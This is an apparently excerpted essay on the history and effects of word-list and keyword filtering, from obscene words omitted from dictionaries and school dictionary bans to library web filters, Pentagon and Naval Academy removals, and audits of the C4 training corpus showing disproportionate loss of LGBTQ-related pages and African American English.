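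The new entries show how much had been missing. The Dutch language magazine Onze Taal counted 64 quotations for one of the two words, the earliest from 1503 and the latest from 1971. Oxford has since revised the entry for "cunt", and Language Hat's *New Words in the OED* reproduces its first two citations. The first is an Oxfordshire street name of about 1230, "Gropecuntelane", and the second comes from a collection of proverbs in a manuscript written before 1325. The entry also suggests an Old English origin. The word had probably not yet acquired its present force if people could use it in a street name, and historians need dated examples like these to work out when that changed.

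For written English, the omission mostly caused delay, because the old books were still there in 1957 and Burchfield's readers could go through them. But nobody can now record how people used these words in conversation in 1900, and the lavatory graffiti of the time survives only where someone like Read wrote it down.

### A publisher overrules his editor

Philip Gove, who edited *Webster's Third New International Dictionary* for the American firm G. and C. Merriam (1961), believed that a dictionary should describe the language as people use it. He wrote an entry for "fuck" in which he defined the verb as "to copulate with" and noted that people considered it obscene and usually unprintable.

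The firm's president, Gordon Gallan, told Gove to delete the word. Gallan accepted that it was widely used, but he expected buyers to misinterpret its inclusion and feared that sales would suffer badly. He had no legal reason to remove it, because a federal judge had cleared the way for an American edition of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* in 1959. Several reviewers then criticised the dictionary for leaving the word out, though they avoided printing it themselves. Gove called the deletion the only direct interference from outside the editorial staff.

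Other publishers printed offensive words before Merriam did. Uchida notes that the *Penguin English Dictionary* of 1965 was the first in about 200 years to print all the common four-letter words. The *American Heritage Dictionary* of 1969 was the first American dictionary to define "fuck". Merriam gave in with a desk dictionary in March 1973, a few months after Gove's death.

### One word and the whole dictionary goes

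Gallan's worry about buyers had some basis, at least for schools. In April 1977 the school board of Eldon, Missouri, banned the *American Heritage Dictionary*. The American Library Association's *Newsletter on Intellectual Freedom* (1977) reports that Roy Herren, a highway patrol trooper, had complained about 39 "objectionable" words. A review committee recommended keeping the dictionary, but the board overruled it six to none. Herren said that if people learn such words, it should be "in the streets and in the gutter". Mary Groves, a resident, replied that a child who uses a word has the right to look it up, and that the dictionary also contains "love", "affection" and "honesty".

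Eldon's pupils therefore lost a whole dictionary over thirty-nine words. C4's word-list rule has the same effect on a smaller scale, because it discards any page that contains a listed word. An editor can cut just the entries they object to, but a school board can only keep the dictionary, remove it, or restrict who may open it.

In January 2010, a parent called the principal of Oak Meadows Elementary School in Menifee, California, to complain that the entries describing oral sex in *Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary* were too explicit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dictionary definition raises ruckus at Menifee school*, the school immediately removed the dictionaries from its fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms, where children are about nine to eleven. The president of the school board called this absurd, since the district used the same dictionary for its spelling bees.

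Accounts differ on which entry caused the trouble. The National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC, 2010) said that the tenth edition, the one involved, did not contain the term "oral sex", but a post on a University of Illinois blog quotes a Merriam-Webster definition of it. That definition may come from another edition, and the parent may instead have found the names of particular sex acts.

The committee the school set up met within days and returned the books. The Los Angeles Times' *Banned dictionary to return to Riverside County school* reports that no parent came to the meeting to object. Pupils took permission slips home, and parents could choose a different dictionary.

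Other removals are less well documented. According to the Illinois post, Carlsbad, New Mexico, banned a Merriam-Webster dictionary in 1982 because it defined certain four-letter words. After a 2023 Florida law let parents challenge material they considered sexual, the Escambia County school district removed dictionaries from its libraries to check them for inappropriate content. Snopes (2024), a fact-checking site, considered it inaccurate to call the dictionaries "banned" because the removal was temporary. In January 2024 it could not establish whether the review had finished.

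The Illinois post argues that after a dictionary is removed, adults will keep using the words and children will still need to find out what they mean, but will ask on the street instead. Herren thought such words belonged on the street. His position is coherent if the aim is to keep the school from seeming to approve of the words, but it makes much less sense as a way to protect children, because the dictionary labels a word as offensive to most people and a friend in the playground is unlikely to mention it.

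### Does an entry endorse the word?

Many people treat a dictionary as an authority that decides which words to admit. When the OED added the two words in 1972, *The Times* of London wrote of their acceptance into the commonwealth of the English language, but added that one of them "may still be unprintable in The Times without inverted commas to justify it". The inverted commas would show that the newspaper was mentioning the word rather than using it.

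The objection is more serious for slurs than for swear words, because slurs target a group of people. Rhizome's *Censorship of dictionaries* records that the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, asked dictionaries to change their definition of the best-known slur against Black people, but not to remove the word. It doesn't give the result. A definition that gives only the name of the group can make the slur seem like just another name for those people, and a hurried reader may miss a warning that follows in small type.

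Lexicographers reply that an entry records what people say, whether or not they should say it. Gove went further in his private notes, writing that a word has no power to injure and can't even offend unless readers and hearers choose to take offence. David Skinner, who tells Gove's story in *The American Scholar*, finds this much too one-sided. He is surely right, since people who are verbally abused in the street don't choose to be offended. Skinner gives more credit to Gove's belief that a word's effect depends on where it appears. Gove's notes refer to the critic Winifred Nowottny, who wrote that there are only "words in bad or good places". A dictionary is a fairly good place, since few people have started swearing because of its definitions.

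The 1963 edition of Oxford's dictionary for foreign learners marked a few offensive words "taboo" and told learners never to use them, "even though they may be encountered in print". Including these words has a practical purpose, because learners have to understand a word to avoid it. If the dictionary omits the word, they may find out that it is offensive only by using it.

But the same dictionary also supports the critics. Uchida shows that an earlier edition had labelled the slur against Black people "colloquial", which would lead a student in Tokyo to think it suitable for friendly conversation. The 1963 edition replaced this label with a warning sign, and the 1989 edition added an explanation that people generally use the word to offend deliberately. The dictionary had included the word all along, but for years its entry misled the people who relied on it. The argument that recording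 is not approval therefore holds only if the record is accurate, and an accurate record of a slur has to include the fact that it is insulting. That argument is compatible with the NAACP's request but not with removing the entry.

Labels can also be flawed, although readers can see a label and disagree with it. Uchida found that, of the words he checked, the 1963 edition labelled only "bugger" as "taboo", and he called the reasoning a mystery. Later editions distinguished "derogatory" from "offensive" so finely that he could not always tell the two apart. Burchfield sometimes added his own opinion of whether educated people would accept a usage, which no earlier OED editor had deliberately done.

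### Five senses of "bed"

Some of the complaints about school dictionaries involved words that nobody would call obscene. Education Week (1981) mentions bans over the multiple definitions of "bed", "knock" and "shack". Time's *The Growing Battle of the Books* adds that the Texas Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic women's society, were among those who objected to "bed" as a transitive verb in the *American Heritage Dictionary*. An ordinary entry for the word might run like this:

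1. *noun* A piece of furniture for sleeping on.
2. *noun* A plot of ground where plants grow.
3. *noun* The bottom of a river or the sea.
4. *transitive verb* To set plants in soil.
5. *transitive verb* To have sex with someone.

The objectors evidently disliked the fifth sense of "bed" and presumably accepted the other four. Their complaint may be silly, but it is about one specific sense, and a word list can't separate a word's senses. A filter that lists "bed" removes pages about hospital beds, flower beds and river beds, while a filter that doesn't list it lets through every use of the fifth sense. A lexicographer can number the senses and attach a warning to one of them.

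An entry can also record that a word's offensiveness depends on who is speaking. Uchida quotes the 1995 edition of a Longman dictionary for learners, which describes "queer", in the sense of homosexual, as "considered offensive when used by people who are not homosexual". A reader unfamiliar with the word can learn from this that it is a reclaimed slur. C4's rule would delete an online dictionary's page for any listed word, along with the warning that the word is offensive.

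## What happens when libraries and archives remove items by keyword?

In Eldon and Menifee, a person complained about particular dictionary entries. Since about 2000, American schools, libraries and government offices have often used software instead of complaints to identify material. A program or a catalogue search looks for certain terms, and staff block, move or remove what it finds. These searches are more like a word-list filter than anything Bowdler or the Inquisition did, and researchers have measured how often one kind of software makes mistakes.

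### Filters on library computers

The Children's Internet Protection Act of December 2000 requires American schools and libraries that take federal money to block web pages that are obscene or harmful to minors. PBS reported two years later that 73% of schools had filters. By then, teenagers were using the web to look up things they might not want to ask a parent or doctor about, such as birth control and depression.

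Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a study in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002, imitated a teenager's searches. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the 3,987 results by content. Of these, 2,467 had health information, 516 were pornographic and the rest were neither. Then they tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness. On average the products blocked these shares:

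| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 91% |

For a sample of this size, moving from the least strict setting to the moderate one would block about 15 more pornographic pages and 90 more health pages. Moving from moderate to strictest would block about five more pornographic pages and roughly 470 more health pages, though this second comparison is very approximate because the published rates are rounded. Choosing the strictest setting over the moderate one would make sense only if a librarian thought that letting through one pornographic page was roughly ninety times as bad as blocking one health page.

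Richardson and colleagues considered the effect of the least strict setting on general health information fairly minor. But even at that setting, the products blocked about 10% of the health pages found by some searches on sexuality, using terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the strictest setting, they blocked about half of the sexual-health sites, according to The Advocate (2002). The choice of setting made more difference than the choice of product, and California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reports that only one of 20 school and library systems questioned used the least strict setting.

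Government Technology reports that some filters, at their strictest settings, blocked a page of facts about genital herpes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a government guide to birth control. One company's filter blocked another federal fact sheet on herpes even at its least strict setting. Richardson expected some filters to block reports of her own study because those reports mention the same subjects.

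These products sorted sites into categories instead of relying on a simple word list, and Vicky Rideout, who co-wrote the study, attributed the losses to settings that block many categories at once. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of tightening a filter than about word matching. Filters have changed since 2002, but they still often miss obscene material and can still block information on medical treatment, drugs and relationships, according to Tutor (2025) in *Parents' Survey*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

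### An author named Gay

In 2023 the public library system of Huntsville and Madison County, Alabama, reviewed its children's and young adult books for sexually explicit material. Managers used an automated keyword search and a list from Clean Up Alabama, a group that campaigns against certain library books. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama library mistakenly adds children's book to "explicit" list*, they identified 233 books to review and possibly move out of the children's section. One was *Read Me a Story, Stella*, a picture book about a girl and her brother who read together and build a dog house. It was apparently listed because of the surname of its author, Marie-Louise Gay.

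The book was not on Clean Up Alabama's list. The library's director, Cindy Hewitt, told CNN that the search had looked for "gay" in titles, authors' names and subject lines. She said the library wanted to find out which books people were likely to challenge so that it could keep the collection intact. In the account that Alabama Public Radio carried, she said that staff should decide which books to move to an older age group, before outsiders dictated those decisions. Both explanations may well be true, but moving books to another section already gives the campaigners some of what they want.

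The publisher called the mistake laughable, and the surname got most of the attention. But a program that ignored authors' names would still have flagged a picture book about a boy with two fathers if the catalogue described it as being about gay parents. Hewitt said the review was never meant to ban or censor books on LGBTQ topics. If so, "gay" was the wrong word to search for, because it doesn't indicate that a book is sexually explicit.

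After complaints from library staff and the public, the library stopped all its reviews. The error embarrassed the library, but *Read Me a Story, Stella* remained available to borrow because the search had only produced a list for people to check.

### The Enola Gay

On 26 February 2025, following an executive order by President Trump, the US Department of Defense ordered the armed services to remove posts, photographs and videos that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The services had about a week, and any that couldn't finish in time had to temporarily take down everything they had published during the Biden administration.

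In MPR News' *The Pentagon's DEI purge*, officials told the Associated Press that they used AI tools to search military websites for dozens of words, including "gay", "bias" and "female". When the program found one, it added "DEI" to the item's web address, which marked the item for removal. This did not work well on social media, so service members went through years of posts by hand, at night and at weekends.

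*Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) describes a database of the flagged images that the Associated Press obtained. It included pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, a California dredging project with an engineer named Gay, and biologists recording the weight, size and "gender" of fish. The reporters had to guess why each image was there, but an official quoted in Louisville Public Media's *Pentagon restores webpages of Black veterans, Navajo Code Talkers and others* confirmed that "gay" and "gender" were search terms and that the search had caught the Enola Gay.

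Unlike the fish and the bomber, most of the marked items were about women and minorities, including one of the first women to pass the Marines' infantry training. Officials disagreed about whether such "firsts" counted as history, which they could keep, or as DEI. When they were unsure they usually removed the item, because a senior officer could lose his job if a banned post stayed up. As with Shutterstock's list, false alarms did little harm to the people doing the filtering, but here they harmed the people in the pictures.

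On 7 March a Defense Department account dismissed the reports about the Enola Gay as "fake news". Later that month Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, admitted that because of "AI tools and other software" the department had taken down some important content by mistake. By then it had begun to restore pages that people had complained about:

| Subject of the pages | Who objected | Position in late March 2025 |
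|---|---|---|
| Navajo Code Talkers, Native Americans who sent coded messages in the Second World War | Native American tribes | Some pages restored, days after the tribes' complaint |
| Jackie Robinson, the baseball player, who had served in the army | Politicians and the public | Restored |
| Charles Calvin Rogers, a Black general who won the Medal of Honor, and a Japanese American regiment | Politicians and the public | Restored |
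| Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black military pilots | Politicians and the public | Some pages restored, others still missing |
| Women Airforce Service Pilots of the Second World War | Carey Lohrenz, one of the Navy's first female F-14 pilots | Not restored |

Officials said that most of the removed images were gone for good and that staff would be careful about restoring others without approval from senior leaders. Federal law required the services to keep archive copies. But each unit was responsible for its own copies, and many workers only took screenshots, which would be hard to rebuild a page from.

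### Two searches of one library

The Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland, began a similar review of its library in March 2025. A Navy spokesman told Good Morning America that officials searched the catalogue by keyword, found about 900 books, and then examined them closely to decide which to remove. They removed 381. According to CBS News' *Most books pulled from Naval Academy library returned to the shelves*, these included Maya Angelou's autobiography, *Memorializing the Holocaust*, and a history of African Americans in the Second World War. The original order had been verbal and vague, so the reviewers had no clear rule to apply to the 900 books, and human review doesn't help much without one.

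The Department of Defense then issued written instructions on 9 May. In *Reviewing the Department's Military Educational Institution Library Collections* (2025), it told librarians to search for 20 Library of Congress subject headings, the standard labels cataloguers use to record what a book is about. The librarians were to look only at books published after 2010 and set the matches aside for expert review. A footnote describes subject searches as "more precise than keyword-based searches".

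After a second search of the same shelves, two months later and for the same policy, the academy removed 21 books, according to *Naval Academy Settles on Shorter List of Banned Books* (2025). Only nine of them were among the original 381. The date limit probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain the 12 books that appeared only on the second list.

Subject headings have their own weakness, because they record a book's topic but not the author's view of it. The Pentagon had set out to remove books that promoted certain ideas, but its search also found books by or about people who criticised those ideas. One of the 21 books argued that civil rights laws had done little to bring women and Black people into the workforce, and a conservative think tank had praised it. Another was a study of Black conservative intellectuals. Even so, the second search had an advantage over a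 web filter, because a cataloguer had already labelled each book by subject, and most web pages have no such label.

### Asking a chatbot

An Iowa law of May 2023, Senate File 496, requires schools to exclude books whose sexual content makes them unsuitable for pupils' ages. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, reports that the Mason City school district used ChatGPT to help identify books to remove.

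In principle, a chatbot could tell a novel about rape from pornography, which a word list can't do, because a chatbot does not match words. But C4's filter at least searches the whole text of the page it rejects, while a chatbot may have only a title to go on. *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), a post on the American Library Association's blog, lists lack of access to the full text among the reasons not to rely on chatbots.

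To test how much the question affects the answer, Stroshane also asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of some books from a list of 2,266 titles, and it did. Texas's lieutenant governor had threatened to cut the funding of school districts that kept any book on the list, which the post describes as primarily AI-generated. Stroshane presents the summaries as a rebuttal of the case against the books, but a chatbot asked for merits will generally produce some. The experiment is better evidence for his other point, that officials can get the verdict they want by choosing the prompt.

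A Texas school district used AI to review its books and removed 40 titles, including *To Kill a Mockingbird*, according to PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans*. In several cases the AI recommended removing books because other places had banned them, according to a 2026 PEN America report that Alaska Native News (2026) quotes in *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000*. Yaghel made a similar complaint in 1624 about prayer books that reproduced earlier correctors' mistakes.

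### Whose books go

PEN America's latest count is 11,982 bans in public schools in 2025–26, affecting 7,370 works (Free Speech Center, *PEN America*, 2026). It counted 6,870 bans the year before (Zaru, *Report warns of 'disturbing' normalization of book bans in US schools*, 2025). Texas had 8,193 of the latest bans (Ardary, *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says*, 2026) and Florida had more than 3,200, so the two states account for about 95% of the total. PEN America links the rise in Texas to a 2025 state law against "profane" and "indecent" library books.

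These totals depend on what counts as a ban. PEN America counts books that a school removes even temporarily. The American Library Association counts only permanent removals, and its most recent annual figure, published in April 2026, is about 5,600.

The best figures on the kinds of books affected are a year older. Particle.news' *School Book Bans Now Heavily Target Nonfiction, PEN America Says* reports that 44% of the titles removed in 2024–25 featured people of colour and 39% featured LGBTQ people. These figures count books about a group, whoever wrote them. They would mean more if we knew what share of all school library books feature each group. If 44% of the books in a library featured people of colour, removing books at random would give the same result. Random removal seems unlikely to explain the LGBTQ figure, since few school libraries can have four such books in every ten.

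The figures also don't show how many of these books a keyword search or a chatbot picked out. People still start the process. Spears (2026), in *Who Decides What Books are in Your Child's School Library?*, cites American Library Association data for 2025, in which pressure groups, officials and other decision makers began nearly 92% of attempts to censor library material and individual parents began fewer than 3%.

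### How people found the mistakes

People noticed the errors in Huntsville and at the Pentagon because there was a written list of what the search found. Library staff in Huntsville could see the titles. Pentagon officials kept a database to show that they were following the law on federal archives, and reporters obtained it. The Naval Academy published its list of 381 titles, unlike the other two service academies. Readers of such a list need no expertise to spot a mistake like the inclusion of the Enola Gay, which is an aeroplane.

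Nobody had a list like that for the library web filters. *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) found that organisations with medical pages usually didn't know that filters were blocking them. Richardson suggested a single website where anyone could check whether the filters blocked a page. The filter company N2H2 replied that it already offered such a service.

Complaints also give a skewed picture of the errors. The Pentagon restored pages about a baseball star and a famous regiment, whose admirers noticed the removals and could complain. It also removed a Marine Corps photograph titled "Deadlift contenders raise the bar pound by pound", for reasons the reporters couldn't work out, and no group like a tribal government was likely to object. Counting the complaints would not have given the Pentagon an error rate. Richardson and colleagues could calculate one because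 they chose their pages before they knew which ones the filters would block.

An objection succeeds only if someone in authority agrees that there was a mistake, or can be made to act. Lohrenz's complaint about the women pilots concerned pages that some officials thought they were supposed to delete. Families at schools for military children went to court over books removed under the same policies, though it isn't clear that they were chosen by keyword search. Air Force Times (2025) reported that in October 2025 a federal judge ordered five of the schools to put the books back while the case continued. Publishers Weekly reported that in March 2026 she refused to dismiss the case, which concerns 596 titles.

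When a school district relies on a chatbot, it may be unclear whom to challenge. The *AI Harm Report* from EPIC, an American privacy group, asks whether authors and communities harmed by a wrong list are supposed to "argue with a computer". They can argue with the district, which chose to use the chatbot and acted on its answers, but only if they know that it used one.

When a word-list filter drops someone's page from a pretraining corpus, that person is in much the same position as the health organisations in 2002. Nobody notifies them, and the page stays online, so they have no reason to suspect it was dropped. To find the filter's errors, someone has to run it again and examine what it removes.

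## What did the best-known word list remove from web training data?

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues built C4 with and without its word list and compared the two. Google had published the code for building the corpus but not the corpus itself because, according to Orr, its lawyers would not allow it. Running the code cost thousands of dollars, so outsiders couldn't easily check what it produced. Dodge and colleagues paid for the computing, made three versions from the April 2019 crawl, and put them all online for anyone to download.

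| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | English pages only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Without the word list | Everything except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | Everything | 365 million | 156 billion |

(Tokens here are roughly words and punctuation marks.)

The third version is the second with the word list applied. Pages in the second but not the third had passed every other test, so only the list removed them. This comparison is impossible for a corpus whose builders published only the finished version.

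### A fifth of the text

The list removed 30 million of the 395 million documents (7.6%) and 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (21%). The share of tokens is larger because the removed documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens each, compared with 427 for the documents that stayed.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* gives exact, slightly lower counts for the main part of the same corpora. By those counts, the list removed 28.5 million documents, or 7.3% of the documents and 19.5% of the bytes. The removed documents were again about three times as long as the kept ones, averaging about 7,000 bytes compared with 2,300.

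The 7.6% figure understates the loss. A language model learns from every token it reads, so the 21% figure matters more for training.

The list was still a small part of the whole cleaning process, since the other rules had already cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion. But those rules mostly targeted menus, fragments, placeholder text and duplicates. The remaining text was mostly continuous English prose, and the list removed a fifth of it.

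### Why long texts suffer

C4's rule deletes a page for a single match. A longer page has more chances to contain one, so it can be much more likely to be deleted.

Suppose that listed words turn up at random, at an average rate of r per word, and that one appearance has no bearing on the next. The chance that any particular word is not on the list is 1 − r. The chance that all n words of a text are off the list is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). The filter deletes the text in every other case, so the probability of deletion is:

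1 − e^(−rn)

The table applies this to three texts that each use one listed word in every 10,000, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Text | Length in words | Listed words expected | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short web page | 400 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Long essay | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Book | 80,000 | 8 | Over 99.9% |

The three texts contain swear words at the same rate, so most readers would consider them equally clean. The chance of deletion reaches one half at about 6,900 words, the length of a long magazine article.

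Real words cluster instead, because a writer who mentions a subject once will usually keep writing about it for a while. Church measured this in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*. About 1.5% of Associated Press stories from 1990 used the word "hostages" in their second half, but among stories that had used it in their first half, 56% did. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) also finds that words come in bursts and lulls, and attributes the bursts to what the words mean.

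Clustering protects many long texts, because the same number of listed words is packed into fewer of them. If the words in the example always came in groups of five, the book's chance of deletion would fall from over 99.9% to about 80%, and the essay's from 39% to under 10%. Subject matters too. A history of canal building could easily run to 80,000 words without a match, while a novel with modern dialogue probably couldn't. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reliably predict what would happen to a particular book. Even so, adding a chapter never makes a book safer from the filter, because the chapter may contain a listed word and can't cancel a match elsewhere.

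It is hard to tell from two averages how much of the gap between 1,400 tokens and 427 comes from this mechanism. The listed words may also be more common in kinds of writing that tend to be long, such as erotic stories.

### What the pages were about

Nobody can read 30 million pages, so Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed documents and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. The program gave each document a score for every word, high if the document used the word often and few other documents used it, and then grouped documents with similar scores. Dodge and colleagues looked at the most distinctive words in each group to see what it was about.

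Sixteen of the 50 groups were largely sexual, and these contained 31% of the sampled documents. Other groups were about science, medicine, health, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

The safest reading of the audit is that sexual material made up roughly a third of the removals, and that a large share of the rest was ordinary writing on subjects the C4 team had no wish to exclude. The audit doesn't show that the other 69% was harmless, because some of those groups consisted of hate speech, which the team did want to remove. The labels also describe whole groups, not individual documents. A page on contraception may well have landed in a sexual group because it shares so much vocabulary with the other pages there, and an abusive rant about a politician may have landed in a political one. Dodge and colleagues warn that even human readers would not fully agree on which documents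 were inappropriate.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) shows how such mixtures arise. It collects sentences containing words that commonly appear on word lists, though not necessarily on the C4 list. One sentence, which contains "abortion", says that a person can be a good Christian in a society where abortion is legal. Another, which contains "raped", calls for criminals to be raped and dumped at the roadside.

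The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model that Google built C4 to train. T5 processes text as a sequence of pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and the T5 team compiled the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered corpus. Listed words did not occur in that corpus, so they did not get their own pieces, and T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### Pages that mention "lesbian" or "gay"

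Dodge and colleagues next asked whether the list was more likely to remove pages that mention certain groups of people. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated a statistic called pointwise mutual information for each. It compares two probabilities:

PMI = log [ P(removed, given that the page mentions the group) ÷ P(removed) ]

A PMI of zero means that pages mentioning the group disappear at the same rate as other pages. If the list removes 7.6% of all pages and 15.2% of those that mention a group, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is the logarithm of 2.

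The highest value belonged to "lesbian", followed by "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". The lowest belonged to "European", "white", "straight", "Christian" and "black".

The terms at the top all name a sexual orientation, and pages that use them are presumably more likely to contain other sexual words. "Heterosexual" came third from the top, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were both in the lower half, so the ranking does not simply run from minorities to majorities. "Straight", "white" and "black" are near the bottom partly because they have other meanings. They mostly occur in sentences about roads, paint and coffee, which weakens any connection with the list.

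Pornographic sites also use "lesbian" as a category, so a high PMI for the word could mean that the list removed pornography, as intended, or that it removed writing about lesbians' lives. The auditors therefore read random samples of 50 removed documents. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be "non-offensive or non-sexual". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

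So the list correctly removed most of these pages, by the standard its users had in mind. The samples are small, and the true share of pages removed by mistake could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

The samples show what share of the removed pages was inoffensive, but not what share of the inoffensive pages the list removed. The second share would be a better measure of the damage to what a model can learn about lesbians. Suppose the list removed 100,000 pages mentioning the word, 22,000 of them inoffensive. If another 22,000 inoffensive pages stayed in C4, the list removed half of the good material, which would be a serious gap in the corpus. If 220,000 stayed, it removed one page in eleven, and the loss might be hard to notice.

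### Whose English

All of this concerns text about groups. To learn about text by them, the auditors would have needed to know who wrote each page. They considered it infeasible to work this out for web pages, and ethically questionable to try. They looked at dialect instead, with a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, had developed from tweets. The procedure had four steps:

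1. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor collected 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached. They matched each tweet to a census block group, a small area where 600 to 3,000 people typically live.
2. For each user they averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from.
3. They fitted a model with four vocabularies, one for each percentage. The model expects people to write roughly as their neighbourhood's make-up would suggest, but the words of a message can override this. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can count as White-aligned if its words are typical of white areas.
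4. Dodge and colleagues applied the model to every page in C4, with and without the word list. It gave each page four probabilities, and they assigned the page to the dialect with the highest one.

The model picks up real features of African American English. Blodgett and colleagues found the spelling "sholl", for "sure", about 1,800 times as likely in the vocabulary for Black areas as in the others. Sentences such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habitual action, were about 12 times as common in tweets by the users whose language best fitted that vocabulary as in tweets by those who best fitted the White one. The Asian vocabulary worked badly because it collected Spanish and other foreign words and was only weakly connected with where Asian Americans live, so the C4 audit calls that category "other".

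| Dialect assigned | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

A page in AAE was therefore nearly seven times as likely to be removed as a White-aligned page. One reason is probably that the list includes a reclaimed slur that some Black speakers use among friends. Another may be that a model trained on casual tweets labels mostly casual pages as AAE, and people swear more in casual writing of any kind.

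The 42% applies to text labeled as AAE, not to all writing by Black people. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not African American. A Black journalist's column in standard English would normally be labeled White-aligned. The labels also come from a model built on tweets, which may not label web pages reliably.

The results were different for text about Black people. "African American", which has no second meaning that could have lowered its rank, came sixth from the bottom in the ranking of identity terms, below "man" and "Asian". If the dialect labels are even roughly right, the list removed a great deal of writing in AAE but left most writing about African Americans in place. Such a corpus would contain many descriptions of Black Americans by other people and rather little of how many Black Americans talk to each other.

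The table also allows a rough count of pages. About 255,000 AAE pages remained in C4, so the list must have removed around 185,000. It also removed some 24 million White-aligned pages. These counts are approximate, partly because the published rates are slightly inconsistent, since a loss of 6.2% from nearly the whole corpus can't add up to a loss of 7.6% overall. Nearly everything the list removed was in White-aligned English, but AAE was harmed because it lost a much larger share of its pages.

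AAE would have been scarce even without the list, making up about 0.11% of the corpus instead of 0.07%. People may write less of it on web pages than on Twitter, or the model may fail to detect it there. An earlier filter could also have removed some. C4 includes a page only if a language detector gives it at least a 99% probability of being English, and Blodgett and colleagues found that such detectors perform worse on AAE than on white Americans' tweets.

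### What got through

The list was meant to rid C4 of offensive text, but estimates of how much remains vary with the detection method. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked several corpora in two ways. A search for terms from a separate list of offensive words marked 0.01% of C4's documents as toxic, the lowest share of any corpus in the comparison. A toxicity classifier marked 5.75%, or about 21 million documents.

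Some of that difference is real abuse expressed in polite words, and some comes from how the researchers counted. They ran the classifier on each sentence and labeled the whole document toxic if it flagged even one, which again made longer documents more likely to be labeled toxic.

The word search also found general obscenities only 47 times in all of C4, but potentially offensive terms for minorities 158,000 times. Those terms make up only about one token in a million, and some of the uses were surely harmless. But the difference suggests that the list's contributors had covered swearing much more thoroughly than slurs, which would make sense, since they were trying to keep a search box respectable.

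Orr mentions that the Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, even though the word is on the list. Perhaps someone added the word to the public list after Google's team had chosen a version.

### The auditors' advice

Dodge and colleagues advised builders against using word lists. They argued that the C4 list deprives particular groups of a benefit, because a model trained on little text by or about a group will work poorly for its members, for example in translation or search. The prediction is reasonable, but the audit compared corpora and did not test it by training models on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

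The evidence is strongest against this list combined with this rule. Deleting 1,400-token pages for a single word is very hard to defend after seeing what gets deleted. The case against all word lists is weaker. The auditors read removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that most were sexual or offensive, and a builder who drops the list without replacing it will train on those pages too.

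They also asked builders to document what their filters exclude and what the finished corpus contains. This advice is easier to accept because it applies to every kind of filter and doesn't require agreement about word lists.

C4 stayed in use. *Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of the auditors worked. Its builders used trained classifiers to remove toxic text from their own web crawl. They then added C4, as Meta had done for its LLaMA models, and put it through their own filters as well. This could not restore the pages that the word list had removed from C4, though some of them may have come in through the newer crawl.

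## Which communities do later audits find removed most?

The 2021 audit of C4 found heavy losses among pages in African American English (AAE) but light losses among pages that mention African Americans. Four later studies cover more corpora and more filters. Two examine whose writing is removed. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for AAE in 12 corpora, and *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves. The other two count mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier tracked the names of well-known people through seven filters, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) also tracked words for gender and nationality.

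### Counting AAE again

Deas and colleagues used the same dialect classifier as the 2021 auditors, on the same two versions of C4. The classifier counted 447,032 documents as AAE in the version made without the word list and 280,604 in the version made with it, a loss of 37%. The 2021 audit found a 42% loss, and the gap probably comes from small differences in how the two teams counted. The second audit adds only limited support to the first, because running the same classifier on the same corpus will repeat any mistake the classifier makes.

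Deas and colleagues took the new step of having people read the texts. They recruited three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics, and collected judgments on 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out. The readers first judged whether a text contained any identifiable features of AAE. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

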